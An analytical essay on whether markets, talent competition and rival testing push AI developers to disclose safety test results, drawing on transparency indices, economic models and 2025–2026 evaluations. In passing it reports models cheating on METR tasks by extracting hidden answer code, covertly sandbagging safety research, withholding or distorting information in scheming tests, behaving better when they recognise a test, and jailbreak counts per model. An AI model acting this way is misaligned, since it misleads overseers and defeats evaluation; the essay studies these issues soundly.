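Strong customer pressure on developers to be open should show in what they publish. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual study led from Stanford, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models, including training data, handling of risks and economic impact. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the average score fell to 40, from 58 a year earlier. Part of that fall may be because the index changed its criteria and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies did become much less open by its measure, including Meta, which fell from 60 to 31.

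The 13 companies in the index fall into three groups, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15 (Stanford University, 2025). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes these differences to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, not to industry-wide incentives. This fits poorly with the unraveling view, which relies on an industry-wide incentive to disclose. However, the index covers far more than safety results, and scores would also vary widely if only the better firms found disclosure worthwhile.

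The Indian Express reports on a SemiAnalysis count that covered only safety results. The research firm examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It counted specific results tied to a named model, but not general statements that a developer had tested for safety.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
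|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three dangers SemiAnalysis considered (cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control). SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American companies, several of which publish safety reports with their main models. Its count also gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model. Among health plans, the share of patients in plans that disclosed was nearly twice the share of plans that disclosed, and weighting the SemiAnalysis count by use might similarly make the Chinese developers look better.

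Still, silence on this scale is informative, because trusting customers alone could account for only half of it in the uniform model. Treating each release as a separate firm, the other models would need quite extreme values to produce a silent share of 96 per cent:

- If disclosure were free and customers fully sceptical, only about 7 per cent of releases could have a test result to disclose.
- If every release had a result, disclosing it would have to cost 0.48, almost the entire value of an average product.
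- If disclosure cost only 0.05, customers could be bearing no more than about a tenth of the harm.

The first and third explanations seem more plausible than the second, since a developer that has run a standard test can easily publish the score. These two have different remedies. A requirement to test would help if few developers test, but informing customers better would change little if they don't pay for protecting others.

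### What business customers reward

Many people use AI through a product that another company has built on a developer's model. That company loses customers or pays penalties when the product goes wrong, so it has its own reasons to care about safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) uses an economic model to work out how much of this incentive is passed on to the developer. In one of its examples, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

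The developer first decides how much to spend on making its model safer. It then bargains with each business customer over a fee for access. Each customer can add its own safety training, and finally the customers compete with one another to sell their products. The developer bears none of the cost of accidents, so its only reason to invest is that customers will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

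Let n be the developer's investment and k a customer's own. The final product's safety is k + n^ρ, where ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the developer's general training transfers imperfectly to any one customer's business. Each customer has a target level of safety and adds just enough to reach it. With ρ at 0.5 and a target of 10, this gives:

| Developer's investment (n) | Safety this gives every customer | What each customer adds | Safety of the final product |
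|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 64 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 144 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Until the developer reaches the target by itself, its investment saves each customer from doing the work separately but doesn't make the final product any safer. The developer's reward is only the part of that saving it gets through bargaining.

Suppose there are ten customers, investment costs the same for everyone, and the developer charges a flat subscription and has as much bargaining power as each customer. Under Tsoy's formulas, the developer invests 6.25, although 25 would be best for it and its customers together. The product reaches 10 in either case, but total spending is about 80 instead of 74 because the ten customers each repeat work that the developer could have done once. With many more customers, the developer may do all the safety work, since each improvement serves all of them, but then nobody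 makes up the difference if it underinvests.

Competition between the business customers has the opposite effect. A company whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. If five companies sell fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's similarity scale from 0 to 1) and doubling safety training halves accident costs, each would aim for about 50 per cent more safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Each company's safety work hurts the others, which is a negative externality, but there is almost no complementarity because in Tsoy's approximation none of them changes its own investment in response.

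In Tsoy's analysis, business customers know how safe a developer's AI model is when they negotiate the fee. If they didn't know, the fee would depend on how safe they expected the model to be, and a developer that invested more in safety without showing it would gain little. A developer with a safer model therefore has a good reason to show its test results to business customers, perhaps privately. The analysis covers only everyday errors that more training can reduce, not catastrophic risks.

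Business customers may ask for more disclosure. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses are considerably more open than the two that sell to consumers and the seven that do both. The gap is widest, at about five to one, in what they disclose about how they build their models, which is different from disclosing safety results. With only four companies in the business group, one unusually open developer could account for much of the gap. The index records what sellers publish, so it can't show whether any buyer chose a model because of that disclosure.

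### When an outsider publishes the result

A developer's silence matters less if someone else tests its product. In San Francisco, the review site Yelp began showing restaurants' official hygiene scores on their pages. The restaurants had no say in this, and customers saw the scores while choosing where to eat. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with Yelp and the city, found that showing the scores reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to the others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants' pages reduced intentions to buy by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that had received one alert became less likely to receive another.

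AI now has rankings of this kind. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions, looking for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on most of a category of dangerous requests. It found 448 for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 without finding any for the other two. It showed each company the findings before publication and withheld details that would help attackers. FAR.AI tried only a sample of possible attacks, so a model with no jailbreaks found may still be insecure.

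Rankings could also make developers voluntarily disclose less. In the uniform model with a disclosure cost c of 0.1 and customers who bear all the harm, suppose an outsider will test and publish each product's quality with probability r, and developers must decide whether to disclose before they know if it will. A developer at the disclosure threshold, with quality t, expects rt + (1 − r)t/2 from staying silent, so the threshold rises from 2c to 2c/(1 − r).

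| Chance that an outsider publishes the result | Developers that stay silent | Products whose quality customers never learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% |

Over most of the range, the ranking replaces developers' own disclosures without reducing the number of products that customers know nothing about, but it changes which products those are. With no ranking, they are the worst fifth. With a 50 per cent chance of a ranking, customers learn about half of that worst fifth, and some better products stay unknown instead. This is probably an improvement, since the worst products are the most likely to cause an accident.

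A published ranking can also give a developer a reason to disclose. Customers who have seen a poor score may take further silence to mean that the developer has not fixed the problem, so a developer that has fixed it gains by proving it. A developer that expects outside testers also has more reason to run the test first, which makes it harder to claim that it stayed silent because it had no results.

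Jailbreak rankings are a weak way to influence customers' choices because they measure a kind of safety that customers have little selfish reason to pay for. Diners can use a low restaurant score to protect themselves, whereas a low jailbreak score mostly indicates a risk to the public from what other users might do. It also shows those users which chatbot to try. Regulators, insurers and journalists may be more interested in the ranking than customers are.

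### Testing how AI buyers respond

A cloud company that sells access to several developers' models could run the most useful experiment. It could show safety results next to the price for a random half of its business customers, with a note wherever a developer has published none. If the note reduced a developer's sales about as much as a bad score would, customers would be treating missing results as bad results, as the unraveling argument assumes. If the note had no effect but good and bad scores did, customers would be noticing scores without treating missing ones as a bad sign, and a standard form that makes gaps obvious might not be enough to fix that.

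Researchers could also measure the trust directly by asking buyers to guess how often a model's safeguards fail when its developer hasn't disclosed test results, then comparing the guesses with an independent test of the same model. Contract records would also help if they show how often buyers ask for test results and whether buyers ever reject a supplier for refusing to share them.

FAR.AI's ranking separated four well-known models sharply enough to serve as a rough natural experiment. Researchers could check whether business customers moved away from the two weaker models in the weeks after it was published. A small effect would be hard to detect, though, because developers replace their models every few months and customers also switch for price and ability.

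A study of how buyers respond to disclosed safety results should include at least two kinds of result, one about failures that hurt the buyer's own business and one about misuse that hurts strangers. If buyers respond only to the first, customer pressure may be enough to make developers publish how often their chatbots give bad legal advice, but not how often disguised harmful requests get past their safeguards.

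## Does competition for talent reward or punish candour?

Customers have little selfish reason to pay for safety when the danger falls on strangers. AI researchers may care more about those strangers, and developers bid heavily for researchers because they are scarce. If researchers prefer an employer that publishes its bad results, competition for staff could supply some of the pressure that customers don't. But rivals can also learn from published results what to copy and whom to hire, and bad results may deter the recruits that the developer hoped to attract.

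### What openness is worth in pay

If researchers value openness, they should accept lower pay in jobs that allow it. Comparing salaries across researchers would not show this, because the ablest scientists can get both more freedom and more money. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern 2004) instead compares the offers made to each of a group of postdoctoral biologists who held several job offers at once. Jobs that gave them more room for science, such as freedom to publish, paid less, even outside universities. The pattern depends on comparing offers to the same person, as one would expect if differences in ability hide it in comparisons between people.

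Suppose a developer pays each of 500 researchers $1 million a year. If openness let it pay 5 per cent less, it would save $25 million a year. *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026) reports that the coding-tool company Cursor was said to have lured a single intern with a $20 million package. A mild preference for openness across a whole staff can therefore be worth as much to the developer as one star, but it probably won't keep a star whom a rival badly wants.

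Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, give a more general reason to expect savings. In their model, an organisation needs weaker financial incentives when its staff share its mission. They add that matching staff to mission can also entrench resistance to innovation. A developer that hired people for their love of openness might likewise struggle to persuade them to withhold a result that would mostly help attackers.

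Stern's biologists, however, wanted to publish their own discoveries. A researcher can value that without caring whether the employer publishes an embarrassing failure rate. The wage evidence therefore better supports the claim that competition for talent rewards open research than the claim that it rewards candour about safety.

### What rivals and recruits learn

A safety paper normally names the people who did the work. This gives researchers credit, for which they may accept lower pay, but it also lets rivals see whom to recruit. A developer could leave the names off, but would lose much of the recruiting benefit. Renbarger and Weber describe AI companies' intellectual property as held mainly in the minds of top researchers. If so, a paper that outlines a new filter may help a rival most by identifying the person who can build it.

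When one developer discloses its failures and its rivals do not, job candidates may conclude that the candid developer is the worse place to work.

### Why a recruiting advantage depends on rivals

A reputation for candour attracts staff only if it is better than other employers' reputations. Suppose developers A and B each earn 5 if both stay silent, and disclosing reduces a developer's earnings by 2 because its rival copies its methods and poaches its staff. A developer that discloses alone gains staff worth g, while its silent rival loses staff worth l. If both disclose, neither gains an advantage. Disclosing therefore changes A's earnings by g − 2 if B is silent and by l − 2 if B discloses.

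The table lists A's payoff first, then B's. When candour is rare, a developer that discloses alone attracts people who would otherwise have stayed in universities, so it gains 3 and its rival loses only 1. When staff expect candour everywhere, a developer that discloses alone gains only 1, but a silent developer loses 3 because some of its researchers leave the industry.

| | Candour is rare (g = 3, l = 1) | Staff expect candour (g = 1, l = 3) |
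|---|---|---|
| Both silent | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Only A discloses | 6, 4 | 4, 2 |
| Both disclose | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Where candour is rare, A gains 1 by disclosing if B is silent and loses 1 if B discloses too. Disclosure decisions are then strategic substitutes, and in equilibrium exactly one developer discloses. Where staff expect candour, A loses 1 by disclosing if B is silent and gains 1 if B discloses too. The decisions are then strategic complements, and in equilibrium the developers either both disclose or both stay silent.

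The outcome depends on whether the candid developer's gain, g, or the silent developer's loss, l, is larger. If the two developers compete for a fixed group of researchers, A gains only the people B loses, so g equals l and one developer's disclosure doesn't change the other's incentive to disclose. A relative advantage makes their disclosures substitutes only if g is larger than l.

Complementary safety effort doesn't necessarily change this. Suppose each disclosure also leads the other developer to do extra safety work worth 0.5 to the developer that disclosed. Where candour is rare, disclosing is then worth 1.5 if the rival stays silent and −0.5 if the rival also discloses, so still only one developer discloses. For both to disclose, the benefit from the rival's safety work would have to exceed 1.

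Health plans often used accreditation to stand apart from competitors, which makes them rather like the developers in the table's first column. If AI hiring works the same way, one developer could build a reputation for candour and keep it for years while no other developer finds it worthwhile to do the same.

### When employees cannot speak

Job seekers also learn about an employer from people who work there or have left. In an early draft, *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied contracts that stop American employees from discussing problems such as harassment and unsafe working conditions. Thirteen states restricted these contracts between 2018 and 2020. They used about 50 million job postings to compare vacancies for the same occupation at the same firm in states with and without the new laws.

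Vacancies closed 2.14 per cent sooner after the laws, or about 0.8 days sooner on an average of 38.5 days. Workplace safety improved and fewer employees left. Profitability also rose, although the profit data allow only a weaker comparison between firms.

deHaan and colleagues argue that firms hadn't dropped the contracts themselves, despite these gains, because job seekers can't easily tell which firms silence their staff. A firm acting alone would therefore suffer from its employees' complaints without gaining a believable reputation for openness. In the table's terms, g is very small. But in the table, developers earn less when both disclose than when both stay silent, whereas these employers seem to have done better once all of them had to be more open.

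The laws had no significant effect on vacancies for highly skilled jobs. deHaan and colleagues had expected a smaller effect there, since skilled applicants have other ways to find out about an employer. AI researchers probably do too, because they often know people at several developers. They may learn little from published safety results that they wouldn't hear from friends.

### How mobile staff change the cost of disclosure

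When rivals can easily learn a firm's secrets by hiring its employees, the firm protects less by staying silent, so it should disclose more.

*Employee mobility, noncompete agreements, product-market competition, and company disclosure* (Aobdia, 2018) compares companies across American states that differ in how readily they enforce noncompete agreements, which bar departing employees from working for a competitor. Companies with headquarters in stricter states disclosed less to investors, and analyses of several changes in enforcement confirmed the pattern. Some of the results came from companies with rivals nearby. Aobdia attributes the pattern to rivals knowing less about one another where staff can't move, so that each disclosure reveals more.

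Related studies use the inevitable disclosure doctrine, under which a court can stop employees who know trade secrets from joining a rival, on the grounds that they would inevitably use what they know. State courts have adopted the doctrine at different times since the 1970s, which lets researchers compare firms before and after. Klasa, Ortiz-Molina and colleagues (2015) found that firms faced less risk of rivals obtaining their secrets once their state's courts recognised the doctrine. Li, Lin and Zhang (2018), in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, found that firms revealed less about who their customers were after the doctrine was recognised, especially in industries where new competitors were likely to enter.

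*The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward‐looking financial information* reports the opposite effect. After courts recognised the doctrine, firms published earnings forecasts more often and further ahead. One proposed reason is that managers who can't easily leave focus more on the long term. Aobdia also counted earnings forecasts, so the two studies' results conflict on a fairly similar measure.

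The study of customer names is probably the best guide to safety remedies, because competitors can use a remedy directly, just as they can use a customer's name. A failure rate is more like an earnings forecast, which mostly interests outsiders. Tying researchers to their employer might therefore lead developers to keep their filters secret without much affecting whether they publish failure rates.

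Freer movement of staff can also change how firms behave. Flammer and Kacperczyk (2019) found that when state courts rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine, making it easier for staff to join competitors, firms in those states put more money and effort into social responsibility. They suggest that the firms did so partly to keep employees from leaving. A developer whose researchers can easily leave may similarly take more care over safety, although social responsibility covers much more than safety and need not involve disclosing anything.

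### When staff carry the results with them

Safety specialists have repeatedly moved between AI developers. John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and joined Thinking Machines in February 2025. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, left in November 2024 and also went to Thinking Machines. By August 2026 she had announced another departure and was reportedly returning to OpenAI (Exame, *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários*, 2026). Such specialists know which tests found problems and which safeguards failed, whether or not their former employers published that information.

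In the earlier uniform model, 60 per cent of firms stayed silent when the disclosure cost c was 0.3. Suppose that cost comes entirely from what rivals learn, and that departing staff will tell them anyway with probability m. A silent firm then expects to lose mc, so the threshold below which firms stay silent falls from 2c to 2c(1 − m). If m is 0.5, only 30 per cent of firms stay silent.

The effect is different when a firm wants its rivals to know the result, as in the core model of complementary effort. Rivals then learn some of it from staff who join them, which reduces both the benefit and the cost of disclosure in the same proportion. This alone doesn't change when the firm discloses, but the firm gains or loses less by doing so. Costs that staff moves don't reduce, such as the time it takes to write a careful report, therefore matter more, and can make a developer less likely to send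 its rivals a formal warning.

It is uncertain how much information staff pass on when they change firms. Cowgill and Freiberg ran an experiment with two finance firms that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. They randomly removed noncompetes from some of the contracts. Recruiters without a noncompete moved between the two firms 30 to 57 per cent more, but there was no sign that they leaked information, and the data ruled out even small effects. However, the recruiters worked on very short contracts and had all signed confidentiality agreements. A safety lead who has spent years learning why certain tests fail would find it harder to avoid using that knowledge at a new firm.

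Even if AI researchers carry safety knowledge with them when they change jobs, it reaches only the firms that hire them. The developers that pay best or have the best reputation will get most of it, and a careless developer that few specialists want to join will get the least. Customers learn nothing from these moves. A written warning to every competitor would reach the careless developer too, and publication would inform both competitors and customers.

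### What AI researchers do

Developers compete openly for staff. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google lost two of its best-known researchers in one week of June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. In August, *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind's Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (The Business Index, 2026) reported that a quarter of departing Google DeepMind researchers joined Anthropic. That figure comes from a business newsletter, so it is only a rough guide.

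Anthropic also scored highest in the 2025 comparison of how openly developers promised to report evaluation results. Money explains the moves at least as well as candour would. Exame calculates that an employee who received $100,000 of Anthropic shares in 2023 would have had about $23 million on paper by August 2026, before accounting for dilution and limits on selling. Even people who joined in late 2025 had seen their shares rise fivefold.

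Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to share the doubt. Exame, citing the news site Axios, reports that Amodei worried that new recruits were coming for the pay and not the mission. Researchers say they want access to computing power, influence over what the company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Some also want to earn as much as they can soon, because they expect AI to take over part of their work. An employer can offer all of these things without publishing bad test results.

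### What they say when they leave

Most researchers who have publicly explained a resignation objected to what their employer was doing rather than to its secrecy. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, wrote in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew (2026). The same week, Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned without giving a specific reason, but wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions (quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*).

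Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leadership on preparing for advanced AI, is an exception. He left in October 2024, citing growing constraints on research and publication, as The Verge Today (2024) reported. OpenAI has still published bad news about its own models since then, including that GPT-6 Astra covertly did poor work on safety research. A company can become more candid about its own tests while giving individual researchers less freedom to publish, which researchers like Stern's biologists would count as a loss.

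Public statements are an unreliable guide to why people leave a company, because someone who expects to work with former colleagues again has good reason to be polite. Half of xAI's founders had left by February 2026, and Tech Brew said the latest two farewells sounded amicable. Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* reports that Caitlin Kalinowski expressed "deep respect" for OpenAI's chief executive and staff when she resigned amid the company's deal with the Pentagon.

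Confidentiality rules also affect what departing employees say. The state laws in deHaan and colleagues' study still let employers protect trade secrets, so someone who leaves an AI developer may be free to call the company reckless but not to describe an unpublished test.

The clearest gap between words and actions appeared in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon had moved there from OpenAI earlier that year, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. On leaving, Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues publicly agreed but were still working there. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills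 everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

Far more staff therefore worry seriously about safety than resign over it. Some of those who stay may think they can do more good inside the company, and others may not want to give up their shares. Either way, a developer that disappoints its staff on safety risks public criticism more than sudden departures. Hubinger's statement was itself a more worrying disclosure than most companies would put in a safety report.

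AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that the resignation also came soon after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their test breaches. Samuel Marks, the other colleague who backed Coxon, cited incidents of this kind. So disclosing a bad result can give a developer's employees grounds to criticise it. But Coxon mainly objected to the race between companies, which would not have ended if they had kept the incidents secret.

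### Measuring the effect on hiring

Researchers could repeat Stern's study with people who hold offers from several AI developers. They would need to record the value of shares as well as salary, and to distinguish the freedom to publish one's own work from the employer's record of publishing bad safety results. If candidates accept less pay only for the freedom to publish their own work, competition for staff will do little to make companies candid.

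The staggered announcements of the 2026 test breaches offer a natural experiment. With the companies' personnel records, researchers could check whether applications fell or resignations rose at each developer after its announcement, compared with developers that had not yet made theirs. This would measure how staff and applicants respond to bad news, but not how they respond to silence, since few outsiders knew that the remaining developers had anything to disclose. Google announced last, however, and candidates could then see that it had waited. A later drop in its applications compared with the others' would suggest a penalty for the delay.

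Researchers could measure poaching by comparing how many outside offers go to employees named on published safety papers with how many go to colleagues of similar seniority whose work stayed internal. Developers could supply some of this data, because they often learn of a rival's offer when an employee asks them to match it.

To tell whether disclosures are substitutes or complements, researchers need to estimate both g and l. When one developer starts publishing a new kind of safety result, they could count how many people it gains (g) and how many each silent competitor loses (l). If most of the newcomers come from universities, g is probably larger than l, and the competitors have little reason to follow. If the silent developers lose more people than the candid one gains, they have a reason to start publishing too.

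## Can rivals and customers believe a disclosed result?

The arguments for full disclosure apply when a firm can withhold a result but cannot falsify it. AI safety tests only partly meet this condition. If a developer reports that its safeguards fail on 3 per cent of a published set of dangerous requests, anyone with access to the chatbot can rerun the test. But the developer can still mislead people with a true figure, because it is much harder to check how many other tests it ran, whether attackers will use similar requests, and whether the chatbot behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

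### How a true figure can mislead

Suppose a chatbot's safeguards really fail on 5 per cent of dangerous requests, but a single test is equally likely to give any figure between 0 and 10 per cent, depending on which requests it includes. A developer that runs one test and publishes it reports 5 per cent on average. If it runs four and publishes only the lowest figure, it reports 2 per cent on average, and with nine tests it reports 1 per cent. Customers who knew about all nine tests could correct the published figure by multiplying it by five. But a developer can't prove that it ran only one test, so customers may doubt its figure even if it did.

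*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of six developers whose published scores on each test can only rise. It measures the gap between these scores and how well the products serve the customers whose needs each test matches best. In the simulation, keeping the test content private narrows this gap on most tests but widens it on a few. The paper presents this result as a hypothesis to investigate, because the gap partly follows from the simulation's design.

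Scoring rules leave just as much room for choice. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. It measured length by how long a task takes a person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
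|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tests can measure |

METR published all three estimates and said none was robust. A developer reporting on itself could have published just one and defended its choice.

Some disclosed results don't apply to the product people use. OpenAI (2025) describes it as common practice to relax a model's external safeguards when testing for dangerous capabilities. The finished chatbot, with its safeguards fully in place, may fail much less often than the model did in the test. A product can also fail more often than the test result suggests if a business customer adds tools that the developer never tested.

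Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that reduced how often two models deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to a task, from 13 to 0.4 per cent in one and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the other. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement might have come from the models getting better at noticing when they were being tested.

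Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. Safe models pass a test 90 per cent of the time. Dangerous models pass 20 per cent of the time if they don't detect that they are being tested, and always pass if they do.

| How often a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Never | 2% |
| Half the time | 7% |
| Always | 11% |

In the last row, passing the test makes a model look slightly more dangerous than before. METR raised a similar worry about GPT-5.6 Sol's successors. The model's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

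Such doubts also discourage disclosure, even if customers don't suspect anyone of lying. Suppose customers in the uniform model bear only a share s of the harm, and move their estimate of a firm's quality only a fraction w of the way from the average towards the level its report or silence implies. The threshold below which firms stay silent then rises from 2c/s to 2c/(sw). If the disclosure cost c is 0.1 and s and w are both 0.5, the silent share doubles from 40 to 80 per cent.

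### When a rival suspects exaggeration

Customers worry that a developer has left out bad results, while a rival that receives a warning worries that the sender has left out reassuring ones. A rival that believes the warning may spend months on safeguards while the sender gets ahead.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* studies two competing laboratories, each with a private early-warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. Because they fear losing their place in the race, the laboratories wait for too high a level of risk before acting, and they fail to act jointly even when warnings are compelling. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap (hysteresis means that an outcome depends on what happened earlier). A laboratory can also undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make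 a danger look worse.

A game with invented payoffs illustrates the reasoning. Let p be the chance that a catastrophe is coming. A safety project lowers a laboratory's payoff by 2. If both laboratories undertake one, they prevent the catastrophe, which adds 10p to each laboratory's payoff. If only one does, its project doesn't prevent the catastrophe, and it falls behind and loses another 2 to its rival.

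Both laboratories prefer two projects to none if p is above 0.2. But a laboratory that expects its rival to start a project can press on and gain 2, so it joins in only if 10p − 2 is more than 2, which requires p to be above 0.4. If it thinks its rival will act with probability r, the threshold is

p = 0.4/r.

When r is 0.5, a laboratory waits until it thinks a catastrophe is 80 per cent likely. When r is below 0.4, it doesn't act even if it is certain a catastrophe will happen. A trap can therefore form when evidence builds up slowly. While p is low, neither laboratory acts, and each gets used to seeing the other press on. By the time p reaches 0.7, both would act if each expected the other to, but neither expects it, so both continue.

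Now suppose only laboratory A has evidence about p, which is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. If p is 0.6 and B believes A's warning, both start projects and each gains 4. If p is 0.1, A doesn't want to start a project but gains 2 if B does, so it wants to send the same warning. If the warning is true, B gets 2 more by starting a project than by not starting one, but if it is false, B loses 4 by starting. If A sends the warning in both cases and B can't check it, B does better to ignore it. A won't start a project alone, so neither laboratory starts one, even when p is 0.6.

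*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that claims that are free to make can still be informative if the two sides' interests are close enough. Here, those interests are too far apart.

B can judge a warning better if it has some evidence of its own. Suppose its early-warning system exposes a false warning with probability v. A warning that survives this check is true with probability 1/(2 − v). B acts if that probability is at least two-thirds, which requires v to be at least 0.5. The early-warning paper likewise finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. A laboratory with no relevant tests can't tell a genuine warning from a tactic, and the warning is unnecessary once the laboratory has confirmed the danger.

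The developer that found the disguised requests can back up its claim by sending them to rivals to try on their own chatbots. Rivals would be much harder to convince of a danger that appears only in an unreleased model, unless they had seen early signs of it in their own models.

Developers may press on even when everyone believes a warning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that in a winner-takes-all race, a limited disaster, even a "Chernobyl moment", would do little to slow developers unless it led to liability or otherwise changed what they stand to gain. In the game above, a charge of 2 on a laboratory that presses on while its rival stops would lower the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 when each is sure the other will act. It would also remove A's reason to exaggerate.

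### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

A rival can also check a developer's model directly. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, report Anthropic's half of the exercise. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mainly by having a version of Claude hold thousands of simulated conversations with them. They looked for excessive flattery, help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine oversight. Overall, they judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning attacks on sporting events, often after just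 a simple request.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models were the best of those tested at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more things up.

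Each company published some results that favoured its competitor. These results are more believable than similar results from a self-test, because neither company gains by praising the other. A developer also can't hide a bad result when a rival has it too.

But the comparisons were rough. OpenAI had developed some of its attacks by probing its own models, so those attacks could have missed weaknesses particular to Claude. Anthropic couldn't use tests that required access to a model's private reasoning, and it relied on Claude to score the conversations, though usually without telling it which model was which. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards and tested through the developer interface, so Bowman and colleagues caution that many of their findings don't apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 before the reports appeared, which made the reports less useful to anyone choosing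 a new model.

Both companies called the exercise a pilot, and OpenAI wrote that standard tools would make future rounds easier. Regular rounds would let each company check whether the other had fixed its problems, but they would also give each a reason to be lenient, since it would know that the other would be testing its models too.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators don't sell competing models, and in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some of them work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations.

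| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second study awaits agreement |
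| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Anthropic gave six METR staff members company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk team. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the model architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the six evaluators' work. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR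 may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluators. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but see less than METR.

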